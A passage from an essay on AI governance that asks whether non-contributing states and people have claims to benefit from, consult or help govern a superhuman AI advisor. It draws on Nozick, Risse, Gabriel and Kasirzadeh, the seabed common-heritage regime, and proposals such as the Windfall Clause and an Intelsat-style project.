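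Even if everyone owns knowledge jointly, training a model on it may not count as taking it. Training a model on a library leaves the library as it was, while mining a nodule leaves one fewer on the ocean floor. Locke's condition for fair taking, that the taker leave enough and as good for others, is therefore easier to meet with knowledge than with nodules. Nozick gives the example of a medical researcher who makes a new drug from chemicals that anyone can buy, and sells it only on his own terms. He argues that the researcher does not make the sick worse off by depriving them of anything, because the chemicals are still plentiful. A company that trains an advisor on published books is in much the same position.

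Nozick's reasoning about patents is less favourable to the owner. Someone else would probably have made the same invention later, and a patent would stop them from using it. He therefore suggests that a patent should last roughly as long as others would have taken to make the discovery. Suppose an advisor finds in one month a hundred drugs that other laboratories would have found over the next ten years, and its owner patents them all for twenty. For the second ten years, the patents would stop those laboratories from using drugs they would have discovered by then. An owner who kept the advisor secret and patented nothing would not block anyone in this way.

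### Who made the advisor?

Botero Arcila explains in *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data?* that models learn the structure of language from their training data and become more capable as the data become more comprehensive and of higher quality. The advisor could not exist without the written record of human knowledge, but it also could not exist without computer chips. If the advisor is worth $100 billion and would be worth nothing if either were missing, each seems to account for the whole $100 billion, which adds up to twice the advisor's value. Showing that human knowledge is essential therefore doesn't show how much of the value comes from it.

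Another test is to compare the companies that could build an advisor with those that couldn't. Much of the published record is open to all of them, but the successful ones differ in their computing power, skilled engineers and money, and on this comparison those account for nearly all the value. The share that comes from human knowledge could also shrink if later systems learn mostly from problems they set and check themselves.

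Any single person contributes close to nothing on either test. If a company deleted everything one Kenyan teacher had ever posted online, the advisor would answer just as well, but if it deleted what everyone had posted, the advisor would be much worse or would not exist. A rule that paid each person for the difference their own data made would pay almost nobody.

The philosopher Mathias Risse's account of data ownership would explain how people can have a claim together that none of them has alone. *Data as Collectively Generated Patterns* (2021) argues that data are patterns that many people generate together, so no familiar model of property, such as oil, intellectual property or labour, fits them well. In a later book, *Political Theory of the Digital Age* (2023), Risse draws on Grotius's writings on the freedom of the seas to develop an account of collective ownership of these patterns.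 He means moral ownership, which the law may or may not recognise. His account also seems to limit the claim to those who helped to generate the patterns, and a farmer who has never used a phone or a computer may have generated hardly any.

Risse (2008), in *Original Ownership of the Earth*, had already defended a claim that doesn't depend on contribution. He argues on secular grounds that the Earth belongs to humankind collectively. Nobody made it and everyone needs its resources to live, so nobody has a prior claim to them. His case for collective ownership of data is almost the opposite, since it rests on people having made the data together.

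Collective ownership of the Earth matters for an advisor because data centres need land, water, energy and metals. *On Collective Ownership of the Earth* (2014) explains that Risse would judge states' claims to control resources and exclude outsiders by a principle that could be justified to all humans as co-owners. On this view, a host state couldn't dismiss outsiders' claims just because the machines are on its territory.

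The claim is modest, however. Olsthoorn's *Common ownership of the earth and the social contract*, which disputes Risse's reading of Grotius, quotes Risse's core idea that co-owners should have an equal opportunity to satisfy their basic needs, so far as this depends on collectively owned resources. Natural resources probably account for only a small part of an advisor's value. Nozick cites an estimate by the economist David Friedman that raw materials in the ground and unimproved land account for at most 5 per cent of American national income. If the same proportion held for an advisor that earned $100 billion a year, natural resources would account for at most $5 billion, or about 62 cents for each of eight billion people.

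### Does using what others left create a debt?

Nozick's most direct attack is on the last premise, that the owner owes everyone else a share. He imagines that your 364 neighbours find a public address system and take turns running it for a day each to entertain the street. You have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed the music. Nozick thinks you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes, since you never agreed to the scheme and may value your day more than a year of broadcasts. He also thinks that nobody may throw books into your house and then demand payment for them.

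He applies this to the whole of civilisation. People benefit from languages and institutions that many forgotten people created, but this does not mean they owe "a general floating debt which the current society can collect". On this view, a company that learns from Euclid and Leibniz owes nothing to people alive today, who did none of that earlier work.

The most detailed reply comes from Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. They describe human knowledge as a global tree to which both earlier generations and people now alive have contributed. Scientists who draw on it join a practice with a norm that the sociologist Robert Merton called communalism, which holds that those who take from shared knowledge should also add to it. Against Nozick, they argue that an AI company is unlike the resident who hears music through an open window, because it makes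 an industrial-scale effort to collect public knowledge and turn it into something it can sell. They also note that Nozick was mainly concerned with debts that others may collect by force, so a company could have a duty of fairness that nobody may enforce. This only partly answers Nozick, because he also denies that the resident who enjoys the music has a duty to take a turn providing it.

The distinction between active and passive benefit is a good answer to the example of the thrown books, but it applies too widely. A consultant who spends ten years in a public library and then sells advice has used public knowledge actively and for profit, yet few people think she owes the world more than her taxes. If active use created the debt, every doctor and engineer would owe one too. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh could accept this and say that an AI company's debt is larger because it uses so much more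 public knowledge. They could also point out that other people can read the same library books, so competition limits what the consultant can charge, whereas the owner of the only superhuman advisor has no competitor. But then the debt would depend largely on the owner's market power, and it would shrink if five companies sold equally good advisors.

Even a sound version of this premise wouldn't settle what the owner owes. If villagers own a wheat field together and one of them bakes bread from its wheat, she owes the others for the wheat, but they don't gain a right to use her oven. Similarly, a company might owe the world for the knowledge it used and pay in money, without letting anyone ask the advisor a question.

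### Five arguments for a share in the benefits

The argument from the tree of knowledge is one of five that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer for the claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including people who contributed nothing directly. An opportunity to benefit would not be enough if people could not use it. The claim covers technologies that can transform many parts of life and create enormous value, and they expect that advanced AI will probably qualify. Both work at Google DeepMind, which builds advanced AI, and they state that the paper doesn't necessarily reflect the company's views.

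In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which can save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations, hiding it under surgical drapes while they worked. It spread only after a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, demonstrated a similar device in 1723. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the design for free. The belt has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. An owner who sold answers from an unreleased advisor would be acting like the Chamberlens, who charged for delivering babies while keeping the forceps secret.

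The argument from human rights starts with the Universal Declaration of 1948, which gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. The French jurist René Cassin, who helped to draft it, regarded science as part of the common heritage of mankind almost twenty years before Pardo's speech. On this argument, if a technology is the only way to meet a basic need, or the best feasible way, that need overrides the holder's right to exclusive control. States have the first duty to provide access, but when they fail, the duty passes to whoever is best able to help, which may be the company that built the advisor.

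This argument can support a right to ask questions as well as a right to benefit, because a health ministry may need the answers in an epidemic. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that AI is not yet necessary in this way for many ordinary uses. They also call the argument "capped", since it no longer applies once people can meet their basic needs. The cap could rise, because better technology may raise the standard of health or education that people can reasonably claim as a right.

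The second argument is about waste. If the owner of an advisor can do something extraordinarily good for others at little cost to itself, it ought to do so. This duty has no cap, and people need not be strict utilitarians to accept it. The obvious objection is that advanced AI is very expensive to build. One reply is that the cost should be judged against the gain. If sharing cost the owner $5 billion a year and others gained $500 billion, the cost would be minor on this view. Some, including the philosopher Richard Miller, hold instead that the absolute size of the sacrifice always matters.

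The paper next considers luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. If it is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, those who can narrow the gap may have a duty to do so, whoever caused it. Critics doubt that unfairness alone creates a duty, and they can also ask why the remedy should be technology instead of money. The paper answers partly that rich countries are not transferring enough money, which suggests that the claim on an advisor would be weaker if they did. It also argues that some goods let people deal with one another as equals, as a linen shirt and leather shoes did in Adam Smith's Britain. An advisor might do the same for a government in trade talks with a state that already has a superhuman one.

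The tree of knowledge gives everyone a claim only if everyone contributed to it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh raise the problem of fishers, farmers, young children and the inhabitants of remote islands, who may not have. They concede that the claim may not be fully universal unless humanity owns some natural resources in common, which is close to Risse's view. As a practical alternative, they propose including everybody, since nobody can trace who contributed what. That is sensible when people's contributions are uncertain, but it doesn't help a newborn baby, who has clearly contributed nothing. For children, they fall back on the duty to keep the whole practice of knowledge going.

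Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's last argument is about the world economy. States and companies cooperate in it on a large scale, treaties and sanctions enforce its rules, and it shapes people's lives whether they agree to it or not. Political philosophers often demand that a national government with these features distribute resources fairly, and some demand the same of the global system. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that this system is unjust, because its trade rules favour rich countries and about 650 million people go hungry, and that those able to correct it have a duty to help. The argument applies however a company made its advisor, but it depends on the system being unjust, which many economists and governments would dispute.

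They don't present any of the five arguments as decisive, but they think that together the arguments rule out a moral right to exclusive benefit, while allowing inventors to receive more than others. They leave open how to share the benefits. A company might give the technology away, sell it cheaply or pay part of its profits into a fund, and ordinary sales could be enough if the price didn't keep too many people out. They also separate the claim to benefit from any right to a say in governing the technology. They write that such a right is probably real and important, but they don't argue for it. Their conclusion would cost AI companies money, but a company could do everything it requires and keep sole control of its system.

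### People who share the risk

A person who contributed nothing to the advisor can still have a claim on it if it puts her in danger. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If companies create a machine far more capable than any human, she shares the risk of catastrophe, so fairness requires that she get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. Bostrom and colleagues draw the general principle that policymakers should consider compensating people for risks that others impose on them. This matters most where the victims would be dead and so could not be compensated afterwards.

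An advisor that only answers questions would probably be less dangerous than the systems they have in mind, though it could still tell someone how to make a weapon. Even a small risk could require a large payment. If the advisor added a one-in-10,000 chance of death for everyone alive, and the owner paid $1 million per expected death, each person would receive $100. The total for eight billion people would be $800 billion, eight times what the owner earns in a year in the earlier example. An owner who had to pay this would have a strong reason to reduce the risk or not build the advisor. Bostrom and colleagues warn that such a rule could inhibit useful innovation if it charged people for the harms they might cause without crediting them for the good.

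They also offer a less demanding reason to share, which they call epsilon-magnanimity. If superintelligence made the world economy 50 to 75 times larger than it was in 2017, 5 per cent of output would pay every person on Earth $40,000 a year. They argue that, at that level of wealth, whether the rich give anything at all matters much more than whether they are very generous. This is an appeal to decency more than to a right that people could claim, but a reluctant government might find it easier to accept.

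The risk could also lead governments to forbid most countries to build their own advisors. Nozick holds that those who prohibit other people's risky activities must compensate anyone the prohibition puts at a disadvantage. Even on his account, then, a state that could have built an advisor would have a claim to compensation, though a state with no prospect of building one would lose little by the ban and could claim little.

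### A right to ask, and a right to govern

Bostrom and colleagues provide one of the better arguments for a right to consult an AI advisor. They suppose that an AI system becomes so persuasive that it can talk almost any unaided person into almost any deal. A signature would then mean very little. They suggest that a person's consent might count only if the person also had a qualified AI advisor. For a small state negotiating a mining contract with a company that has such a system, this would justify access to an advisor whether or not its people had supplied training data. However, the state would need an advisor good enough to protect it, which might not be the company's own.

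A say in governance is harder to justify by what went into the advisor, since suppliers don't usually get seats on their customers' boards. The better arguments concern the power an owner would have over a health ministry that relied on its advisor. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention that wide access might prevent such domination, but they don't develop the point. The claim to a say would be strongest against a sole owner and weak where a dissatisfied ministry could easily switch to another advisor.

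Being affected by a decision doesn't usually give people a vote on it, though. Interest rates set in Washington affect Mexicans, who have no vote at the Federal Reserve. Those who think people who didn't build the advisor should have a say in governing it could answer that Mexicans ought to have more influence at the Federal Reserve too, but that would require a large change in how states deal with one another.

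Bostrom and colleagues raise a different doubt. People defend political participation because it brings more information to a decision, protects everyone's interests, and is good in itself. Bostrom and colleagues raise only the possibility that a superintelligent system would weaken the first two reasons, since it might already have the information and be able to predict what people want. This is less persuasive for a system that only gives advice, because someone still has to decide what to ask and whether to follow the answer. An advisor might predict accurately what Malawians want from a trade deal, but its owner could instead ask what would suit the owner best.

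### Two states that did not pay

Those who did not contribute to an advisor could include both a poor, landlocked state whose languages are seldom written and whose people have left almost no digital trace, and a rich state with good universities that refused to help pay for the advisor and spent the money on tax cuts. The arguments about who has a claim apply very differently to these two states.

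| Ground for a claim | State with almost no digital trace | Rich state that chose not to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ownership of knowledge | A full share | A full share |
| Supplying knowledge and data | Little, or a presumed minimum | A large share |
| Human rights | Strong, up to basic needs | Almost nothing |
| Great good at little cost | Strong | Weaker, since its people would gain less |
| Luck of birth | Strong | Little, except for its own poor |
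| Unjust economic rules | Strong, if the rules have harmed it | Nothing, and it may owe a share itself |
| Collective ownership of the Earth | Up to basic needs | Almost nothing |
| Exposure to risk | The same as everyone else | The same as everyone else |
| Nozick's account | Nothing, unless others forbid it to build | Nothing, unless others forbid it to build |

A poor state does badly only if the size of its claim depends on what its people supplied. Payment in proportion to training data would send most of the money to countries that are already rich, which is a problem for anyone who rests the case mainly on data. Joint ownership of knowledge avoids this, since heirs can inherit a farm they never worked on, but it is the hardest premise to establish. A poor state's best claims rest on need, luck and risk. These would entitle it to benefit from the advisor and to consult it in an emergency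 or a negotiation. Its claim to a say in governance would depend on how much it came to rely on the advisor.

Permission to ask might also be less useful to this state than to others. A model trained on very little text in a language is likely to answer poorly in it, and a clinic without reliable electricity or an internet connection can't use the model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh count a benefit only if people can actually enjoy it, and they call for investment in infrastructure and in applications that developers design with the people markets have neglected. On their view, the owner and other capable parties would have to do more for this state than give its government access.

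The rich state has a good claim as a supplier of knowledge, since its scientists and writers probably produced much of the training material. It also shares the risk. But it can afford to buy access, so a rule against excluding it would give it most of what it needs. Its children did not choose to stay out of the project, and if some of them are poor, they have the same claims based on need and luck as poor children elsewhere.

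The states that did pay might object that a rich state which did not is a free rider. They could appeal to the principle of fairness, defended by the philosophers Herbert Hart and John Rawls, which holds that when people restrict their own freedom to make a shared scheme work, those who accept the benefits owe the same restraint. Nozick devised his public address system example to refute this principle. If he is right, the rich state owes the builders nothing for the benefits that reach it, and the builders owe the world nothing for the knowledge they used. If he is wrong, both may owe something. People who argue that a company owes mankind for the knowledge it inherited would therefore find it hard to deny that a rich state should help pay for an advisor it uses heavily.

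## What would a common heritage regime for a superhuman advisor look like?

A health ministry with a good moral claim on the advisor would benefit only once some institution answered its questions or sent it money. UNCLOS addressed the same problem with seabed nodules by giving non-contributors a licensing authority for miners, a public operator, reserved sites, a share of the miners' income and a right to buy mining technology. Governments could try to adapt each of these to a superhuman advisor, although they were designed for a place outside every state's territory.

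### From the seabed to the data centre

A mining company needs the Authority's contract to get a title that other states will recognise. An AI company already owns its system under the law of its home state, so a licence from an international advisor authority would add nothing to its title. Governments would have to make the licence worth having by denying chips or customers to companies without one.

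*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research group Forethought, includes a draft treaty that works this way. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do nearly all paid human work more cheaply than people can. Members would need an international body's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and would have to let it check that the model wasn't learning to automate AI research. Countries that trained such models without permission would lose AI-related trade. The limit is harder to maintain than a maximum size for a mining site, because better methods get a stronger model out of the same number of operations, so the draft lets the body change it.

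The Enterprise's counterpart would run an advisor for people who didn't build one and decide whose questions came first. It would probably have to run a company's model rather than build its own, since Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. In one respect this is easier than mining, because copying a finished model costs almost nothing, though the operator would still need machines, electricity and staff. But a model handed over in January may be far behind the owner's best by December, whereas a nodule field doesn't go out of date. The operator would need a right to every new version, so it would always depend on the owner.

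The regime would also have to exist before the advisor did. According to the International Seabed Authority, Eden Charles, the interim head of the Enterprise, has begun drafting its internal rules so that nobody has to build a structure from scratch when a joint venture arrives. Seabed mining has developed slowly enough to allow this, but AI may develop too quickly.

The equivalent of reserved areas would be a fixed share of the advisor's computing time, set aside for the operator. The rule that the company divides and the Authority chooses would partly carry over. An owner that had to split its machines into two halves, without knowing which it would keep, would have no reason to put all the older chips in one half. But once the Authority had chosen, the owner could upgrade the chips in its own half or run a newer model there. The operator would have to keep checking for this, for instance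 by anonymously sending both halves the same questions and comparing the answers.

Reserving computing time also costs the owner much more than reserving a mining site. A mining company that surveys two sites and gives up one loses the cost of a survey, but an AI company that gives up half its capacity loses the use of half the machines it paid for. Unused computing time is lost for good, while the nodules in a reserved area will still be there in a century.

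The closest current proposal to reserved capacity came from a November 2026 summit on AI safety in Barbados. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to set up shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, so that every country had a basic level of computing power. A region that owned its pool would not depend on a foreign company for machines, but it could run only the models available to it.

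Payments on income would carry over most easily, because a company pays only after it has earned something, but that income would be hard to measure. Nodules yield metals with a market price, whereas an advisor's owner may never sell the advisor's best answers. The owner could use them to design drugs or trade shares, and the profit would appear in another part of the business. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) suggests counting the whole corporate group's profits, so that a company can't avoid payment by moving profits to a subsidiary.

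The 1982 rule on technology would become a duty to hand over the model. A model is a file, so it is easier to hand over than a nodule collector and much harder to take back. Whoever receives it can copy it, remove its safeguards or pass it on. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention open release of models, free services and provision by states as routes to universal benefit. For a system that could help someone make a weapon, free services and state provision are safer than open release.

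Training carries over better, and many countries need it before they can use an advisor. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) lists what the least prepared countries should have first: skilled people, some computing power, usable data, existing models they can adapt and a national strategy. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members, and 84 per cent of the least developed countries, had no national AI strategy. Without preparation, many countries might not use a right to ask the advisor questions, just as many members of the Authority do not use their votes.

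### Reserving half the capacity

Some invented numbers show what reserved capacity might be worth:

- The advisor can answer 100 million hard questions a day.
- Each answer costs 50 cents in electricity, maintenance and staff, and customers pay $2.
- The system cost $150 billion to build and will last four years.
- The contributor states have two billion people, and the 150 non-contributor states have six billion.

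If the owner sells every answer, it takes in $200 million a day and spends $50 million. The remaining $150 million a day comes to $219 billion over four years, a profit of $69 billion after building costs, ignoring interest and tax. To break even, the owner has to keep about $103 million of that $150 million each day.

Governments then reserve half the capacity, 50 million questions a day, for non-contributors. What they get depends on who pays to run it.

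| Arrangement | Free answers for non-contributors, per day | Cash for non-contributors, per day | Left for the owner, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing reserved | 0 | 0 | $150 million |
| Operator has no budget | 0 | 0 | $75 million |
| Operator leases its half to the owner for a fifth of sales | 0 | $20 million | $130 million |
| Same lease, with the rent paid in answers | 10 million | 0 | $130 million |
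| Owner pays to run the reserved half | 50 million | 0 | $50 million |
| Contributor states pay to run it | 50 million | 0 | $75 million |

An operator with no budget would have a right to 50 million answers a day but couldn't pay the $25 million a day they cost. With the Enterprise's two-year budget of $794,500, it could run its half of the machines for about 46 minutes. After that, they would sit idle, and the owner would lose half its sales without anyone benefiting. If the rules returned unused time to the owner, the owner would have a reason to want the operator to stay poor.

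The operator could instead lease its half to a partner, as the Enterprise hopes to do with reserved areas. The obvious partner is the owner, because it has the model and the customers. A rent of a fifth of sales from the reserved half would bring in $7.3 billion a year, or about $1.22 for each person in the non-contributor states. The answers would go to whoever can pay $2. The arrangement amounts to a 10 per cent charge on all the owner's sales, which governments could have imposed without reserving anything.

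Taking the rent in answers instead of cash makes more of a difference. At $2 each, the cash would buy the same 10 million answers, so the two rents are worth the same as long as the owner is willing to sell at that price. They differ if the owner raises its price, cuts off a country in a dispute or has to obey an export ban, which are the dangers non-contributors have most reason to fear. Ten million answers a day would give each of six billion people only one answer every 600 days, but would give each of 150 states about 67,000 a day, which could be very useful to ministries, hospitals and universities.

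If contributors must fund the running costs, non-contributors can use all 50 million answers. If the owner pays them instead, it keeps $50 million a day and loses $77 billion over four years, so it wouldn't build the advisor on these terms. It might lose less, because the price could rise with only half the answers for sale. If the owner had to pay for running the reserved part, it would break even with slightly less than 24 per cent of capacity reserved, so a workable share would have to be lower.

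If contributor states pay the running costs, they spend $9.1 billion a year, or $4.56 for each of their people. The owner still doesn't break even, because it has paid for twice as many machines as it can earn from. To leave the owner no worse off, contributor states would have to buy the reserved half at the full price, which would cost $36.5 billion a year, or about $18 a person. Richer states could afford this, but their parliaments would have to keep voting for it, and in 1994 governments removed a much smaller obligation to finance the Enterprise.

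Non-contributors would also have to divide the answers among themselves. If each of the 150 states got an equal share, a country with Nauru's 12,000 people would get about 333,000 answers a day, or 28 per person. If shares were proportional to population, it would get 100 a day in total. Forethought's draft divides money half equally among states and half by population, and the operator could divide answers the same way.

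### How advice differs from ore

Unlike a nodule, an answer can be used by many people at once, so reserved capacity goes further if the operator publishes its answers. Suppose three in five questions match an answer already in its public library. The operator could then handle 125 million questions a day with 50 million new answers. In the version where non-contributors can use the whole reserved half, each person's turn would come every 48 days instead of every 120.

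In this way the operator could share general knowledge equally, such as a treatment for a disease or a better method of storing grain.

Many of the advisor's answers would be suited only to the person or country that asked. A flood plan for a particular valley is of little use elsewhere, and publishing a diagnosis would breach the patient's privacy. For questions like these, non-contributors can share only the advisor's limited computing time. Equal shares might be fair in an ordinary week, but during an epidemic a country with a thousand new cases a day should probably go ahead of one with none. Somebody would need the authority to make that decision quickly.

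Some advice loses its value when rivals have it too. If the advisor predicts that the price of copper will fall next month, the first trader to hear can sell at today's price, but if every trader hears, the price falls at once. In a trade negotiation, the operator could give each side different but equally good advice. Neither would gain an advantage over the other, but they might find a better deal.

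For this to work, both sides would have to trust the operator to keep their questions secret from each other and from the company whose model it runs. The seabed regime also has confidentiality rules, but an AI operator would have far more to protect, since a government's questions could reveal its plans.

Other answers are dangerous to spread. Bostrom and colleagues warn that superintelligence could lead to the discovery of cheap, easily built technologies that could destroy humanity. Stopping people from using them might require extreme surveillance and new kinds of global agreement. Sharing such an answer equally would make everyone less safe, so no state should receive it. That has to include the owner and its government, or they could use "too dangerous to share" as an excuse for keeping valuable answers to themselves. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether the owner obeyed.

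Cases that mix beneficial and dangerous knowledge are harder. To design a vaccine, an advisor might have to work out how a virus could become more infectious. The operator could release the vaccine and withhold the analysis, but non-contributors would then have to trust the vaccine without seeing the work behind it.

### The old objections, applied to AI

Industrial states objected in 1982 that the seabed rules would deter investment. The objection is stronger for AI. Seabed mining was not yet profitable, so bad terms cost companies little at the time. AI companies are already investing, and in the example, reserving half the capacity turns a $69 billion profit into a loss.

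Governments could address this by letting the reserved share rise with profits. Giving up half its capacity would ruin the owner if customers paid $2 a question. If they paid $10, the owner could give up half, pay to run that half and still recover its building costs in less than a year. Governments would have to set the scale before companies built, since the Moon Agreement shows how much investors dislike terms that are set later.

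Investors may also fear that a government will seize the company. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, thinks AGI companies may be more exposed to this than arms manufacturers, because they could earn enormous profits while employing few people and being blamed for job losses elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a promise to share profits might reduce this risk, since other countries would object if the home government nationalised a business that was going to pay them.

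The military objection is also much stronger for AI than for seabed mining. In 1982 Americans worried about losing a technological lead in general, but a nodule collector has little military use. Highly capable AI could plan logistics, operate drones and speed up weapons research. Bostrom expects that the host government may therefore restrict sales abroad, and perhaps keep the best systems from its own citizens. A rule that non-contributors may use reserved capacity only for peaceful purposes, like the rule for the Area, would be hard to apply because a question about moving food to a flooded province resembles one about moving ammunition.

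One reply is to limit the reserved capacity to a list of fields such as medicine, farming and teaching. That would reassure the host government but leave out the trade and mining negotiations in which a small state might need the advisor most. Another reply draws on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) points out that armed forces set up their own satellite systems, which left the shared one mainly commercial. Armed forces could have their own AI systems as well, but their governments would still object if the shared advisor made a rival's army nearly as good as their own.

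Companies could also leave an AI regime more easily than the seabed regime. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone has a fixed location, but a company could copy its model to a data centre in a state that had not joined.

It would still need chips. Forethought imagines countries essential to making them, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, threatening to withhold chips or chip-making equipment from the United States unless it accepts a joint project. This is a serious threat, but most non-contributors couldn't make it. They could close their markets, but a poor country that banned the advisor would mainly hurt its own hospitals. They would need the support of the chip-making states, which might prefer to bargain for themselves.

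The objection to compulsory technology transfer is weaker for AI. The Enterprise could not have mined without the companies' machines, but a ministry can question an advisor over the internet while the model stays with its owner. Some of the technology would still leak, because a user who collects enough answers can train an imitation on them. Sharing an answer also costs very little once the advisor has found it, though the owner may lose sales if it planned to sell the same answer to a thousand hospitals. Governments could limit the duty to publish to answers from the reserved capacity and let the owner sell the rest.

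A superhuman advisor could cause a dispute like the one over mines on land. O'Keefe and colleagues cite research suggesting that new technologies already reduce the advantage poorer countries get from cheap labour. Countries that depend on call centres and bookkeeping could be in Zambia's position, and they would have a similar case for compensation out of the payments on income.

### Sharing the gains without the doctrine

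Four proposals would give outsiders something without declaring AI the common heritage of mankind.

| Proposal | What non-contributors would get | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A share of exceptional profits | The company |
| Open global investment | Shares, if they or somebody else can buy them | The company and its host state |
| Intelsat-style project | A tenth of the equity and limited access | The United States and its partners |
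| Global Fund for AI | Grants for computing power, data and skills | Donors |

A company that signed the Windfall Clause would make a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. In the 2019 talk *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe traced the idea to Bostrom's "common good principle" that advanced AI should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. The 2020 report illustrates the clause with a scale like an income tax. A company gives nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent of anything above that.

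In the report's example, a company makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It gives nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest. The total is about $488 billion, or $49 each for ten billion people. The advisor in the earlier example makes only about $17 billion a year after building costs. If world output is $120 trillion, payments begin at $120 billion, so the advisor would owe nothing, although six billion people might badly want to use it.

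When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, the oil producer Saudi Aramco was the only company with enough profit to owe anything under the clause. They argue that American directors may lawfully sign it partly because their companies would probably never have to pay. The low expected cost makes the clause easy to sign, but it also limits what non-contributors can expect to receive. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether states should receive equal shares, payments should be proportional to population, or poorer countries should get more. No leading AI developer appears to have adopted the clause.

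Bostrom's open global investment model would let people and governments worldwide buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. The host government would promise not to nationalise those companies or impose punitive taxes on them. To make the promise credible, a company could put some of its data centres abroad or install switches that let a group of foreign governments jointly shut the machines down.

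He compares this with an American government project. If Americans owned it equally and nobody else owned any of it, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, would be about 0.96. He estimates that the world's shareholdings today are slightly less unequal, at 0.90 to 0.92. He admits that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, and suggests that governments, charities or a UN-controlled fund could buy shares for them.

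Bostrom's model lets outsiders become contributors by buying shares in the company, but it entitles those who can't buy shares to nothing. Shareholders aren't guaranteed access either, since the host government could still ban exports. One advantage of the model is that it needs no treaty. In an introduction to the August 2025 version, Bostrom calls it "basically the status quo" and says that he doesn't hold it with great conviction. When he wrote, foreigners could already buy shares in several companies that develop AI or supply its developers.

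Intelsat's members invested in the system and paid to use it, and they received satellite service, a return on their capital, and free access to its inventions and technical data. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but after 1973 its share could not exceed 40 per cent. Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969. When competition later forced it to cut prices in rich countries, its rules against price discrimination required it to cut them in poor ones too, so users there benefited from competition that their own markets lacked. But by 2001 developed countries no longer supported the arrangement, and Intelsat became a private company.

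Forethought's 2026 note adapts this to AGI. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, eight other founders would together hold 15 per cent, and later members could buy 23 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, including non-members that agreed not to train frontier models. These non-members would also get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

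For the invented advisor, the 10 per cent would be worth $1.7 billion a year. If only the 150 non-contributor states shared it, each would receive $5.75 million, plus about 14 cents per inhabitant. A state of 200 million people would receive $34.5 million, or 17 cents a head, and a state of 12,000 would receive about $480 a head. This is much less than the rent from leasing the reserved half, partly because shareholders are paid from profits, while the rent comes from sales.

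This is the only one of the four proposals that would give non-contributors both income and access to a frontier system. In exchange, they would give up the right to build their own, and most of them would lose nothing by doing so. The note concedes that its list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but defends the list as possibly the only feasible way to keep one country from deciding everything. The note tentatively favours the plan but reports no current intention to develop it further.

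The UN Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund for AI has the most official backing. Its purpose, in the words of a UN advisory body, is to "put a floor under the AI divide". The 2025 report suggests starting with $1 billion to $3 billion from governments and philanthropies, and spending it over two to four years on the countries with the least capacity. Technology platforms could voluntarily contribute 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would guide the fund, and independent panels would assess its investments.

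The fund would provide assistance that countries could not claim as a right. The General Assembly had asked only for "voluntary financing options", according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. The fund would also do much more to help countries use ordinary AI than to give them access to the world's best system. If it spent $3 billion on running the reserved half in the example, the money would last 120 days.

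In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a summit in New Delhi that the target for a global AI fund was $3 billion, less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). In July he was still preparing his recommendations for the fund, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. At the Barbados summit in November, he called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" and urged governments to begin talks on a framework for managing its risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that he leaves office at the end of December, so if governments want the fund, his successor will probably have to raise the money.
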